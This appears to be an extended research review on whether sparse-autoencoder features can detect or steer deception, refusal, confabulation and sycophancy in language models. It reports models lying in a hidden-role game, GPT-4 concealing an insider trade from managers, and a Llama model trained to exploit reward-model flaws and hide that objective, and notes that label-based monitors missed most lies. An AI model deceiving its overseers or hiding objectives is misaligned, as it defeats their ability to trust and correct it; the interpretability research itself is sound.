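Many labels that match "deception" seem to describe features that respond to words about deception. Neuronpedia's labels include "words related to deception and betrayal" for a feature in Gemma 2 2B and "elements related to betrayal and deception in a narrative context" for one in Gemma 2 9B. Even "falsehoods in political speech", which seems well suited to detecting a candidate's lies, might come from news articles that accuse politicians of lying. The four silent features may therefore have matched their labels even though they didn't activate when the models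 lied.

The game's rules offer a way to check this because they contain words about deception. The subtitle includes "trust, deception, and dangerous elections", and the rules include a discussion of the penalty for deception in speeches. A feature that responds to words about deception should be active on these rules even if it is inactive on the speech. If it is inactive on both, the label is probably wrong. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report activations separately for the rules and the speech.

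The team also ran Gemma on examples from an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on an insider tip and hid this from its managers. The deception features were mostly silent here as well. These examples can't show what happens inside a model while it lies, because Gemma was only reading lies that GPT-4 had told. Gemma might recognise a lie from the context, but it has no reason to represent an intention to deceive anyone. The game is a better test, provided that Gemma wrote the speeches on which the team measured it.

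### Steering more than 100 features in Llama

The team ran its steering experiments on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, using Goodfire's dashboard and the snails and slugs version of the game. They hand-picked over 100 features with labels about deception, lying, scheming, hidden agendas, identity and reporting. They turned features down to −1, which they describe as complete suppression, or up to +1, the maximum.

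Llama kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. The team searched for deception features and turned each one all the way down, but Llama never gave an honest answer. One of these features, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", is almost certainly the one Berg and colleagues used. Llama lied with it set to −1 and to +1.

As a comparison, the team suppressed "Bananas and banana-related concepts" and similar features, and Llama stopped mentioning those subjects. This shows that the dashboard was working, but not that suppressing a feature can change a decision, which the deception test required. Avoiding a word is easy when many others would do, but revealing its role would probably make Llama lose the game it had been told to win. A fairer comparison would have been to suppress a feature known to control another choice, such as whether to refuse a request.

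The paper has no table of how often Llama lied at each setting, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. DeLeeuw and colleagues put Llama's normal lying rate at 90% to 100%. If suppressing a feature lowered that rate from 95% to 70%, Llama would still lie in every game of a three-game test about a third of the time. We can learn even less from turning a feature up, because a rate near 100% has little room to rise.

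The team also mostly steered features one at a time. Berg and colleagues, who saw large effects, steered several together and stayed within the range where Goodfire's features are most stable. The two studies are compatible, since a feature could affect claims of consciousness without affecting whether Llama conceals a role in a game.

An appendix lists three exceptions to the negative result:

- Suppressing three features as far as possible at the same time occasionally prevented lying, but badly damaged the coherence of the output.
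- Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess, in a guilty tone that resembled a public apology more than a move in a game.
- Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that didn't otherwise lead to lies. No other feature did this.

The last exception deserves more attention than it gets in an appendix, because a search for "deception" would find this feature and it affected whether the model lied. The effect could be a fluke, since the team tried more than 100 features and strong steering can have odd effects. A few dozen more trials alongside unrelated features would have helped to settle this. The confession is also interesting, because nobody looking for honesty would search for articles and linking words. Perhaps that feature pushed the model towards the style of official statements,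 which include many apologies.

Other features only changed the wording of the lie or broke the output. Turning up "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" produced incoherent text, and changing features related to identity often left the model repeating "I am" or "Who is". DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the features they adjusted might influence how the model lies rather than whether it lies. They also acknowledge that some of the breakdowns could be cases where the change did stop the lying but also damaged the model's ability to play the game.

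### What separated the insider traders

The study's positive result comes from a second experiment, which didn't select features by label. DeLeeuw and colleagues built 149 prompts from the wording of the earlier stock trading experiment and sorted a 70B Llama model's responses into three groups. "Engagement" meant executing the trade, "helpful" meant finding the trade without executing it, and "refusal" covered everything else, which was most of the responses.

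They then calculated each feature's average activation in the engagement and refusal groups and ranked the features by

|mean(engagement) − mean(refusal)|

DeLeeuw and colleagues also plotted the responses with t-SNE, a method that places items with similar activations near each other on a two-dimensional map. The deceptive and compliant responses formed visible clusters. They conclude that activations can separate the two groups without labels, even though labelled deception features had failed in the game.

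However, the groups don't record whether the model deceived anyone. A model that buys the shares and openly says it is acting on a tip counts as engagement. In the original experiment, the deception came afterwards, when the trader explained the purchase to its manager. The 149 prompts tested willingness to make an illegal trade rather than deception.

The four features that the paper lists as most discriminative fit this reading.

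| Feature | Subject of its label |
|---|---|
| 10180 | Rules for securities markets |
| 17289 | Buying and selling on financial markets |
| 23723 | Code that carries out trades |
| 48374 | Data fields that hold quantities |

An executed trade probably contains a share name, a quantity and perhaps an order in a structured format. A refusal probably mentions securities law. Features for these subjects would separate trades from refusals even if the model had no concept of deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues see the labels as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decisions in finance, but the same features might also separate an honest purchase from an honest lecture on regulation. Comparing insider trades with legal trades written in the same format could test this.

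The prompts also differed from one another, so the clusters may partly reflect which phrases a prompt contained. A t-SNE map doesn't test prediction, and the paper doesn't report accuracy on responses that weren't used to choose the features.

DeLeeuw and colleagues used two SAEs, and neither seems to match the model that wrote the responses. They cite a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B for the responses, but Goodfire trained its 70B SAE on Llama 3.3. The other SAE, Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, was trained on a much smaller model. Both SAEs gave similar clusters, which the researchers take as a sign that the underlying representation of ethical decisions may be robust. But if the 8B model only processed text that the 70B model had written, the agreement suggests that the clusters reflect differences in the text.

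We also can't tell from this study whether features chosen without labels do better than features chosen by label, because its two halves used different tasks, models and measurements. A direct comparison would apply both methods to the same lies in the game. It would also need many honest speeches, and most of the models produced few or none.

### Why a deception feature might stay silent

At least six explanations could account for the results in the game. Their predictions differ, but the study has little data that could distinguish between them.

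| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are wrong | The features are silent on texts about deception too | None from activations |
| The labels describe texts that mention deception | The features are active on such texts and silent on lies | None, although the wording of the labels fits |
| The relevant feature has a different label | A feature outside the search differs between lies and honest answers | One odd case, the feature for linking words |
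| Many features share the work | No single feature separates lies from honest answers, but a combination does | None from the game |
| The SAE doesn't fit the model | Features for ordinary subjects fail as well | Bananas worked in Llama, no equivalent for Gemma |
| The steering was too weak or too blunt | Steering several features works, or the output breaks before the lying stops | Some of both |

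The bananas comparison makes it unlikely that the SAE for Llama was useless or that the steering did nothing. The incoherent outputs suggest that, for at least some features, the steering was too blunt rather than too weak. The first four explanations remain open. The first two could be separated with very little work, for example by running the five Gemma features on a few dozen stories about swindlers. The next two require comparing lies with honest answers across the whole dictionary.

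The study also never ran both tests on the same model. It describes the activity of individual deception features only in Gemma, while the main steering experiments used Llama. If the Llama features were also inactive during the lies, and a steering value of −1 only switches a feature off, suppressing them could not have changed anything. The steering result would then be further evidence that the features were inactive, not separate evidence that they have no influence on lying.

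*Among Us*, a study of models playing a game with hidden impostors, found two SAE features that detected deception well but couldn't be used to steer the model. Failing to control lying by steering with a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature doesn't track lying.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers to detect deception in Gemma 2 27B. Classifiers that used SAE features generally did about as well as those that used the raw activations, or slightly worse, so the SAE features kept most of the relevant information at the one layer tested. Because a classifier can combine many features, that information could be in a single deception feature under another name or spread over hundreds of features.

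### How far the negative result reaches

The study supports the claim that a feature can have "deception" in its label and still stay inactive while a model deceives. One well-documented case would be enough to show this, and DeLeeuw and colleagues report four. Gaps in their records weaken those cases, but the claim also fits what other researchers have found about feature labels. It holds whether the labels were wrong or merely described texts about deception. Either way, someone monitoring these features would have missed most of the lies.

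A claim that deception has no usable features would need far more evidence. The team steered just over 100 features from a dictionary of about 65,000, or roughly 0.2%, and chose them by hand from their labels. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed that finding nothing is weak evidence of absence if the search often misses real features. Goodfire had also removed about 3.5% of the features from its 70B SAE because they were harmful or never active, so no search could find them.

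DeLeeuw and colleagues are often careful about this distinction. They write that the labels may be inaccurate or that the SAEs may not capture the mechanism. But their subtitle calls current safety tools "blind", and they write in their limitations that "models will lie in ways undetectable by current SAE features". Their experiments tested only some features with suggestive labels.

### Follow-up work and peer review

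*The Secret Agenda* appeared as a workshop paper at the AI conference AAAI 2026. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference does. No independent team seems to have published a replication or a detailed reply.

DeLeeuw has continued the work under the account name Solshine, with a better design. In *nanochat-d32 Deception Behavioral SAEs*, DeLeeuw gave a small language model the same prompts repeatedly and compared the honest and deceptive answers that came out by chance. Because the prompts were the same, differences between the two groups are harder to attribute to prompt wording. A classifier using raw activations reached 86.9% balanced accuracy, and the best of 57 SAEs reached 84.5%. Steering the features that best separated the two kinds of answers had no detectable effect. DeLeeuw concludes that this model encodes deception across its whole activation vector.

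That conclusion may be right, but the SAEs are weak evidence for it. Solshine trained them on at most 1,327 answers, and a fault in the training code left about half of the features active at once in many of the SAEs, including the best one. The pattern also varies between models. In the much smaller SmolLM2, 24 of 54 SAEs did better than the raw activations, according to *SmolLM2-135M Deception Behavioral SAEs*.

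A warning in the later work also applies to the original game. Three of the nine prompts used for nanochat assign the model a role such as Fascist or Werewolf, and Solshine writes that these measure whether the model stays in its role, not deception driven by incentives. The notes to another SAE from April 2026, *gemma4_e2b_gf1_behaviorSAE_topk_k16_L10_bnb4bit*, describe such scenarios as "instructed-misalignment prompts". *The Secret Agenda* assigned the same kind of role but also gave the model a goal that lying would serve, so the model's lies reflect more than whether it stayed in character. Still, the silent features may tell us more about role-play than about a model that deceives its users for its own reasons.

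## Why a concept can be in the model and missing from the search

A search for deception can fail before anyone reads a label. The dictionary may have no feature for the concept, or may split it among several. A narrower feature may cover some cases of the concept, or the SAE may fail to reconstruct it. Even a good feature may have no label, have a label that the keywords don't match, or be in a layer that nobody searched. Researchers have measured most of these failures, though usually on much simpler concepts than deception.

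### Rare concepts often have no feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. But *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic study that reported features for deception and sycophancy, found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in a dictionary of 34 million.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that were most active on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept. The researchers repeated this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, and compared the results with how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. Elements named often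 in that text almost always had a feature, while those named rarely usually didn't.

The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below

f₅₀ ≈ 1 / (number of live features)

A feature is live if it was active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens, and dead otherwise. The largest dictionary had a great many dead features.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features | Frequency for an even chance |
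|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | About once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | About once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | About once in 12 million tokens |

If the same rule held for a dictionary of 16,384 features, a concept would need to occur about once in 16,000 tokens to have its own feature. A concept that occurred once in 200,000 tokens would probably not have one. This is a long extrapolation from three dictionaries for one model, and Templeton and colleagues chose concepts with a single, unambiguous name. Deception is much harder to count. Words like "lie" and "fraud" are common, but passages in which an AI assistant knowingly gives a false answer are probably rare.

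The 60% figure also depends on labels. If a borough's feature had a vague label, or was only the sixth most active, the borough counted as missing. The dictionary may therefore have covered more boroughs than the test found. Templeton and colleagues add that a model can identify something through a combination of features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

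### One concept divided among several features

A larger dictionary often replaces a general feature with more specific ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example from Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L".

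They detect this kind of splitting with a k-sparse probe, a classifier that can use only k features. If adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the split. A second feature clearly improved the classifier for the letter L but made little difference for N.

Splitting does little harm when the pieces are easy to recognise, as with capital and lowercase letters, but it matters more for deception. Suppose a dictionary divides deception evenly among eleven features, for fraud, infidelity, bluffing and so on. Together they cover every lie, but each is active in only about 9% of them. A researcher tests one of these features and finds it active in 5 of 50 lies and none of 50 honest answers. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.056, so the feature narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, even without a correction for multiple tests.

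### A general feature with gaps

Chanin and colleagues also found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that seems to respond to words starting with "s". It does this fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81, but doesn't respond to the word "short". Another feature, 1085, responds to "short" and also carries the information that the word starts with "s". They call this effect "feature absorption".

Absorption follows from the penalty on activity in SAE training. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Whenever the word is "short", the activation vector is a + b, and an SAE can reconstruct it in two ways:

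two separate features: 1 × a + 1 × b, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2

one combined feature: √2 × (a + b)/√2, with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined feature has the lower penalty. The general feature then must not activate on "short", or the reconstruction would include *a* twice. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only together with another, and they reproduced it in a toy SAE with four features.

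In Gemma, switching off feature 1085 damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. Once the "starts with S" component was removed from the feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information that the feature had absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. A researcher who moves to a larger dictionary to find rarer concepts may therefore get general features that miss more of the examples they should cover. The measured rates are probably too low, because the researchers counted a case only if the general feature did not activate at all and a single other feature clearly took its place.

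The original test doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a different token. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, uses a version that doesn't require switching features off, so it also works in later layers. Recent work still relies heavily on spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the first-letter test, while *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of related concepts. Nobody seems to have measured absorption for deception or sycophancy.

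If absorption happens there, a feature for insurance fraud could absorb part of a general deception feature, which would then not activate on insurance fraud. The general feature's label wouldn't include this exception, because the explainer receives only texts that activate the feature. Absorption might also explain why some deception features didn't activate in the Secret Hitler game, although that study didn't test for it.

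### What the SAE fails to reconstruct

Features describe only the SAE's reconstruction, x̂. The remainder, e = x − x̂, has no features and so no labels. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% could be in the remainder.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2024) shows that this remainder, the error vector, is not just noise, since a linear function of the original activations can predict about half of it. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, so a larger dictionary may not help if passages containing lies are among them.

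The remainder can contain most of the information about a concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the raw activations. Because the probe is linear, its score splits exactly into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

The reconstruction contributed 1.00 (26% of the total) and the error contributed 2.84 (74%). Removing 50 features selected to reproduce the probe's output changed 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the raw activations. Someone who looked only at the features would have missed most of the information the probe was using.

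This result comes from one probe, and the loss can be much smaller, as it was for the deception classifiers in Gemma 2 27B. A researcher can check the loss for a particular concept by training one classifier on the SAE features and another on the raw activations, using the same examples.

### Different training runs find different features

SAE training starts from random weights set by a random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed, keeping the model, data and data order the same. They matched each feature with one in the other SAE and counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions.

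Separately trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The feature matched with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Someone who searched only that dictionary for the citation feature might have concluded that the model had no such feature.

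Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They classified 52.2% of the features as stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs) and 9.8% as unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Their smaller dictionaries probably explain part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only the decoder directions, which is a less strict test.

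It is unclear whether a deception feature would be stable. Unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, and removing them did little damage to the model's predictions. Labels for stable features more often described phrases, constructions and broader meanings, which seems closer to deception. But unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features), so a feature for a rare behaviour could be among them.

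Unstable features from different runs also covered largely the same region of the model's activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides this region into features differently. A concept might then have its own feature in one dictionary and be split among several in another, even though both dictionaries contain the same information.

Searching more dictionaries helps with most features but much less with unstable ones. Even with ten independent dictionaries, a feature that appears in 5% of runs would be missing from all of them about 60% of the time. Public dictionaries may also not be independent. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

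Some types of SAE are more consistent between runs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of features were unstable in a standard ReLU SAE at similar sparsity, but it accounted for 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Choosing this type would therefore reduce variation between runs but leave more of the model's activity outside the dictionary.

### Missing labels, unexpected labels and other layers

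Neuronpedia doesn't seem to publish the share of its features that have no label. The share of dead features is a poor substitute. Dead features never activate, so an explainer has no examples to read, but they also don't track anything, so a search can skip them without missing a concept. They only make the dictionary look larger than it is. A null finding is weakened by live features without a usable label, and a researcher with the full list of labels can count them.

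A feature can also have an accurate label that nobody would think to search for. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found that feature 2191 was active before every refusal by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The feature promotes almost only versions of the token "as", because the model usually starts its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Another feature that is common in refusals promotes formal words like "hereby", "respectfully" and "pursuant". Kazei doesn't give machine-written labels for these features, but labels based on their output would probably be "say 'as'" and "formal legal language", which a search for "refusal" would miss.

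Kazei's features come from the last layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a different refusal feature at layer 18 of the same model, found by running the model on a refused request for hacking instructions and looking for features that were often and strongly active during the refusal. The two features may do different jobs, because the layer 18 feature is for refusing harmful requests and Kazei's is for admitting ignorance. Still, someone who searched only one layer for "the refusal feature" could easily find one and never learn of the other.

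### A search for a confabulation feature

Kazei also looked for a feature that marks confabulation, which is when a model doesn't know the answer and confidently makes one up. The search didn't rely on labels, but it still found nothing comparable to feature 2191.

Kazei put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B. The model got 235 right and 402 wrong, and refused to answer 147. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, but a second AI system with web search mostly agreed with the grades (κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

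For each question, Kazei recorded the activations at the end of the prompt and ran them through a public SAE with 32,768 features. Kazei then ranked every feature in three ways. One ranking was based on the difference in average activation between refusals and wrong answers, adjusted for how much the activation varies. The other two were based on how closely each feature matched the direction a linear probe had learned for refusals. Only feature 2191 was in the top eight of all three.

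The table shows how often some of the highest-ranked features were active.

| Feature | What it promotes | Refusals | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2191 | "As" | 100% | 49% |
| 4314 | Hedging | 82% | 12% |
| 17077 | Formal language | 97% | 40% |
| Strongest feature for wrong answers | Words about winning awards | 0% | 22% |

Kazei then tested feature 2191 by adding its direction to the activations for 30 questions that the model had got wrong. The most likely first word became a typical refusal opening in all 30 cases, but only about 30% of the answers turned into real refusals. Forcing the model to start with "As", without changing its activations, produced refusals 37% of the time. The feature therefore seems to control how an answer begins more than whether it becomes a refusal.

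The awards feature was active on only 1% of the 235 correct answers, so it partly separates wrong answers from right ones. Kazei considers it a topic feature, because the model did especially badly on questions about obscure film awards. That seems likely, but two or three correct answers are too few to compare right and wrong answers about awards. The next features on the list responded to Nobel Prizes, phrases that begin with "In" and a date, and the form of the question.

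The search is good evidence that no single feature in this dictionary marks wrong answers the way 2191 marks refusals, at least at this point in the model and on these questions. Wrong or missing labels can't explain the result, and the method can find such a feature when one exists, since it found the refusal features. But refusals are an easier target because they start with the same few words, while a wrong answer can start with any name. Kazei limits the claim in this way, writing that "absence of a dictionary feature is not absence of signal".

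The search doesn't establish Kazei's conclusion that confabulation is simply what happens when the model tries to answer without having the fact, and that no internal state marks it. The SAE accounted for only half of the variance in these activations, perhaps partly because Kazei applied an SAE trained on the base model to the chat model. Ranking features one at a time can also miss a concept that the SAE splits across many features. The search covered the last layer, but a probe for whether the answer would be correct did best at layer 18. The search also covered only the moment before the answer, and Kazei cites work that found information about truthfulness concentrated in the answer's tokens.

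Kazei's probes of the raw activations give more direct evidence about the model. On the 784 questions, a probe was 82.4% accurate at predicting whether the answer would be correct. This was 2.4 percentage points better than a baseline that used the question's wording, subject and difficulty category, a difference within the noise, which fits Kazei's conclusion.

However, on two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe on Qwen's activations beat the baseline by 4.4 and 9.6 points, and one on Llama 3.2 3B's activations beat it by 24.9 and 21.3 points. Qwen's activations therefore seem to contain some information about whether its answer will be right, although no feature for this was found. The probe might instead be detecting how hard a question is, since the baselines capture only simple properties of the text. A probe alone also can't show whether the model uses the information.

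### Four null findings, from weakest to strongest

An empty search can lead to at least four different claims. The table lists them in order of how much evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No label matched the query | The query, the search tool, the number of labels searched and the minimum score for a match |
| No feature in this dictionary tracks the concept | A test of every feature on suitable examples, enough examples to detect a feature that covers only part of the concept, and a known feature that the same test finds |
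| No single feature in any dictionary tracks the concept | The same test on dictionaries with different seeds, sizes, designs and layers, plus a reason to expect the same result from dictionaries that nobody has trained |
| The model has no representation of the concept | Failure of linear and more flexible classifiers on the raw activations, at every layer and at the relevant tokens, and no behaviour that requires the concept |

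A label search can show only that no label fits the concept. If the tool always returns its top results, someone has to read them and find that none fits. Kazei's search comes close to showing that a dictionary has no feature for the concept, but only for one concept and one position in the text. It is very hard to show that no possible dictionary would have the feature, because another training run could always produce it.

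Behaviour can sometimes refute the claim that a model lacks a concept, without any feature dictionary. Claude can list all the London boroughs, so it must represent each of them in some form. This is harder with deception, because a model that makes a false statement may simply be wrong, so the statement alone doesn't show that the model represents it as false.

Some invented probabilities illustrate how little a researcher can learn about a model when a dictionary search finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model represents a concept and, if it does, a 60% chance that the dictionary has a single feature for it. If that feature exists, a label search finds it 40% of the time, and a test of every feature's activation finds it 90% of the time. As in the earlier examples, the researcher is assumed to reliably reject false matches.

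| Evidence | Chance that the dictionary has the feature | Chance that the model represents the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 30% | 50% |
| Empty label search | 20% | 43% |
| Empty test of every feature | 4% | 32% |
| Empty search that never misses a feature | 0% | 29% |

In this example, testing every feature nearly settles whether the dictionary has one for the concept. But even if a perfect search finds none, there is still a 29% chance that the model represents the concept, because the dictionary might not include a feature for every concept in the model. Lowering that chance further requires evidence from outside the dictionary, such as probes of the raw activations.

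## Choosing features by activation or effect instead of by label

Researchers can also choose features without reading labels. They can compare how features respond to two sets of texts, train a classifier on the features' activations, or change each feature and measure how the output changes. These methods can find features whose labels are wrong or missing, but they introduce errors that a label search doesn't.

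### Comparing two sets of texts

The most common method is a contrast. For deception, it works like this:

1. Collect texts in which the model deceives someone and texts in which it doesn't.
2. Run the model and the SAE on every text, and record each feature's activation on each token.
3. Reduce each text to one number per feature, usually the largest or the average activation.
4. Rank all the features by how much this number differs between the two sets.

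A common measure of the difference is Cohen's d:

d = (mean on deceptive texts − mean on honest texts) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature's activation averages 3 on deceptive texts and 1 on honest ones, and both sets have a standard deviation of 2, then Cohen's d is 1. By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect. Another measure is AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive text activates the feature more strongly than a random honest one. A feature that doesn't distinguish the two sets scores 0.5.

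Refusal suits this approach because examples are easy to produce. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* used only one example, a refused request for hacking instructions, following a 2024 method from Kyle O'Brien and colleagues. The researchers kept the features that were active on at least five tokens of the refusal, then chose the one that was most effective for steering. They used no comparison text, so the first step probably also let through features for common words and punctuation, leaving most of the selection to the second step.

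The table shows how often Qwen3-4B refused requests from two test sets.

| Requests | No steering | Refusal feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe | 68.5% | 95.0% | 2.3% |
| XSTest, safe | 3.2% | 51.6% | 3.1% |
| Mixed set, unsafe | 76.0% | 93.0% | 1.2% |
| Mixed set, safe | 0.8% | 28.5% | 4.3% |

The chosen feature makes refusals more common, but it also makes the model refuse half of the safe XSTest requests, so it seems to promote refusing in general more than recognising danger. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so a feature that only promoted these phrases would also score well.

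Steering with the random feature nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, but the researchers suggest that it disrupted the model's behaviour indiscriminately. That makes it less useful as a comparison, because incoherent text rarely contains "I'm sorry". A random feature that left the model able to write normally would have been a fairer test.

### Features that carry over to a new situation, and features that don't

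Contrasting two sets of texts finds features that separate those texts. *Among Us* tested whether such features also work on a different kind of deception. The researchers took questions and answers from TruthfulQA, added an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and picked the features of Llama 3.3 70B that differed most between the two instructions. They then measured how well each feature separated impostors from crewmates in the game Among Us.

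| What the label is about | AUROC in the game |
|---|---|
| Promoting honesty | 0.967 |
| Deceptive actions | 0.851 |
| Discussions of manipulation (two features) | 0.675 and 0.638 |
| Honesty (several features) | 0.5 |
| Contexts involving deception | 0.182 |

These labels all sound relevant, but they give little idea of which features work. The last feature is usually more active for crewmates than for impostors. The researchers suggest that it responds when someone analyses deception, which crewmates do when they look for the impostor. A search for "deception" could easily return this feature, and anyone who used it to detect impostors would mostly flag crewmates.

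Here too, the researchers had to test features on the game, where they knew who the impostors were, to learn which two worked well. The impostors' prompts state their role, so a feature could do well by responding to the role rather than to lying. The researchers acknowledge that their detectors might work for such uninteresting reasons.

Steering failed. With small changes to the features, the impostors played as before, and with large ones they began to hallucinate.

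Another comparison used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and to hide this objective. An independent researcher compared all 65,536 features in a dictionary for layer 50 across 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts. In each pair, one response concealed the objective and the other confessed it. Forty-three features reportedly passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. The exact count may be slightly off, because one of the five examples listed has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold.

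Some of these features seem to track phrasing. One is highly active on stock statements such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise such as "That's an excellent question". When the original Llama, without the deceptive training, processed the same responses, the praise feature still showed half the difference. That half must come from the wording, since the original model had no objective to hide. A third feature is more promising because its difference almost completely disappeared in the original model.

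The effect disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation rather than the response alone, so whether a contrast shows any effect can depend on which tokens are averaged. The model was also only reading responses from a dataset, without the prompts that preceded them. The 43 features therefore separate two kinds of text, and the researcher doesn't claim that they cause concealment.

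Matching the compared prompts more closely can remove much of the difference in wording. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) looked for features involved in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. It compared activations on the tokens of the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. Since those tokens are identical, any difference must come from the surrounding text. It also dropped features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflected templates or style.

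Shifting the selected features made four models safer, with less loss of general ability than the same kind of steering on raw activations. It also worked against types of jailbreak that weren't used to choose the features. Fine-tuning gave higher peak safety on three of the four models, but the balance between safety and general ability couldn't be adjusted afterwards. Assogba and colleagues often needed tens to hundreds of features, so searching for a single "jailbreak feature" would have had little chance of matching this result.

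### Training a probe on the features

A contrast scores each feature separately, whereas a probe learns weights for all the features jointly, so that the weighted sum of their activations predicts whether a text is, for example, sycophantic. Researchers then keep the features with the largest weights.

A probe can find a behaviour that is spread over many weak features, but its weights are harder to interpret than they seem. Suppose two features are equally active on the same sycophantic texts. A contrast gives both the same score, but a probe with a sparsity penalty, which pushes weights to zero, might give all the weight to one feature because the other adds no information. The other feature then looks irrelevant even though it tracks sycophancy just as well.

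*A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026; not the O'Brien who worked on refusal) trained a probe on SAE features from several layers of Gemma 2, using pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses. It then used the probe's weights to identify about 3% of the model's neurons and fine-tuned only those.

In one set of tests, the model chose between a sycophantic answer and a neutral one. The 2B model's share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. A model that picked answers at random would also score 50%, so the two drops could mean that the model stopped deferring to users or that it could no longer tell the options apart. Fine-tuning neurons chosen with a probe on raw activations gave similar results, with slightly more sycophancy in all three subjects.

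The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how much information the SAE features keep. In one passage, the probe on SAE features is 93% to 100% accurate and the probe on raw activations is 100% accurate. In another, the accuracies are 80% and about 60%, respectively.

### Ranking features by their effect on the output

Contrasts and probes look for features that are active when a behaviour occurs. If the goal is to change the behaviour, it makes more sense to select features by what they do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, calculate an output score for each feature:

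1. They project the feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it should promote.
2. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,".
3. They amplify the feature strongly and look at the most highly ranked of the 20 tokens.
4. They calculate P = (1 − r/|V|) × p, where r is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The score is P with steering minus P without it.

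If steering raises the token "hair" from almost nothing to the top rank with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. One feature of Gemma 2 2B has roughly this score, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Another feature is active on the word "primary" but has an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary".

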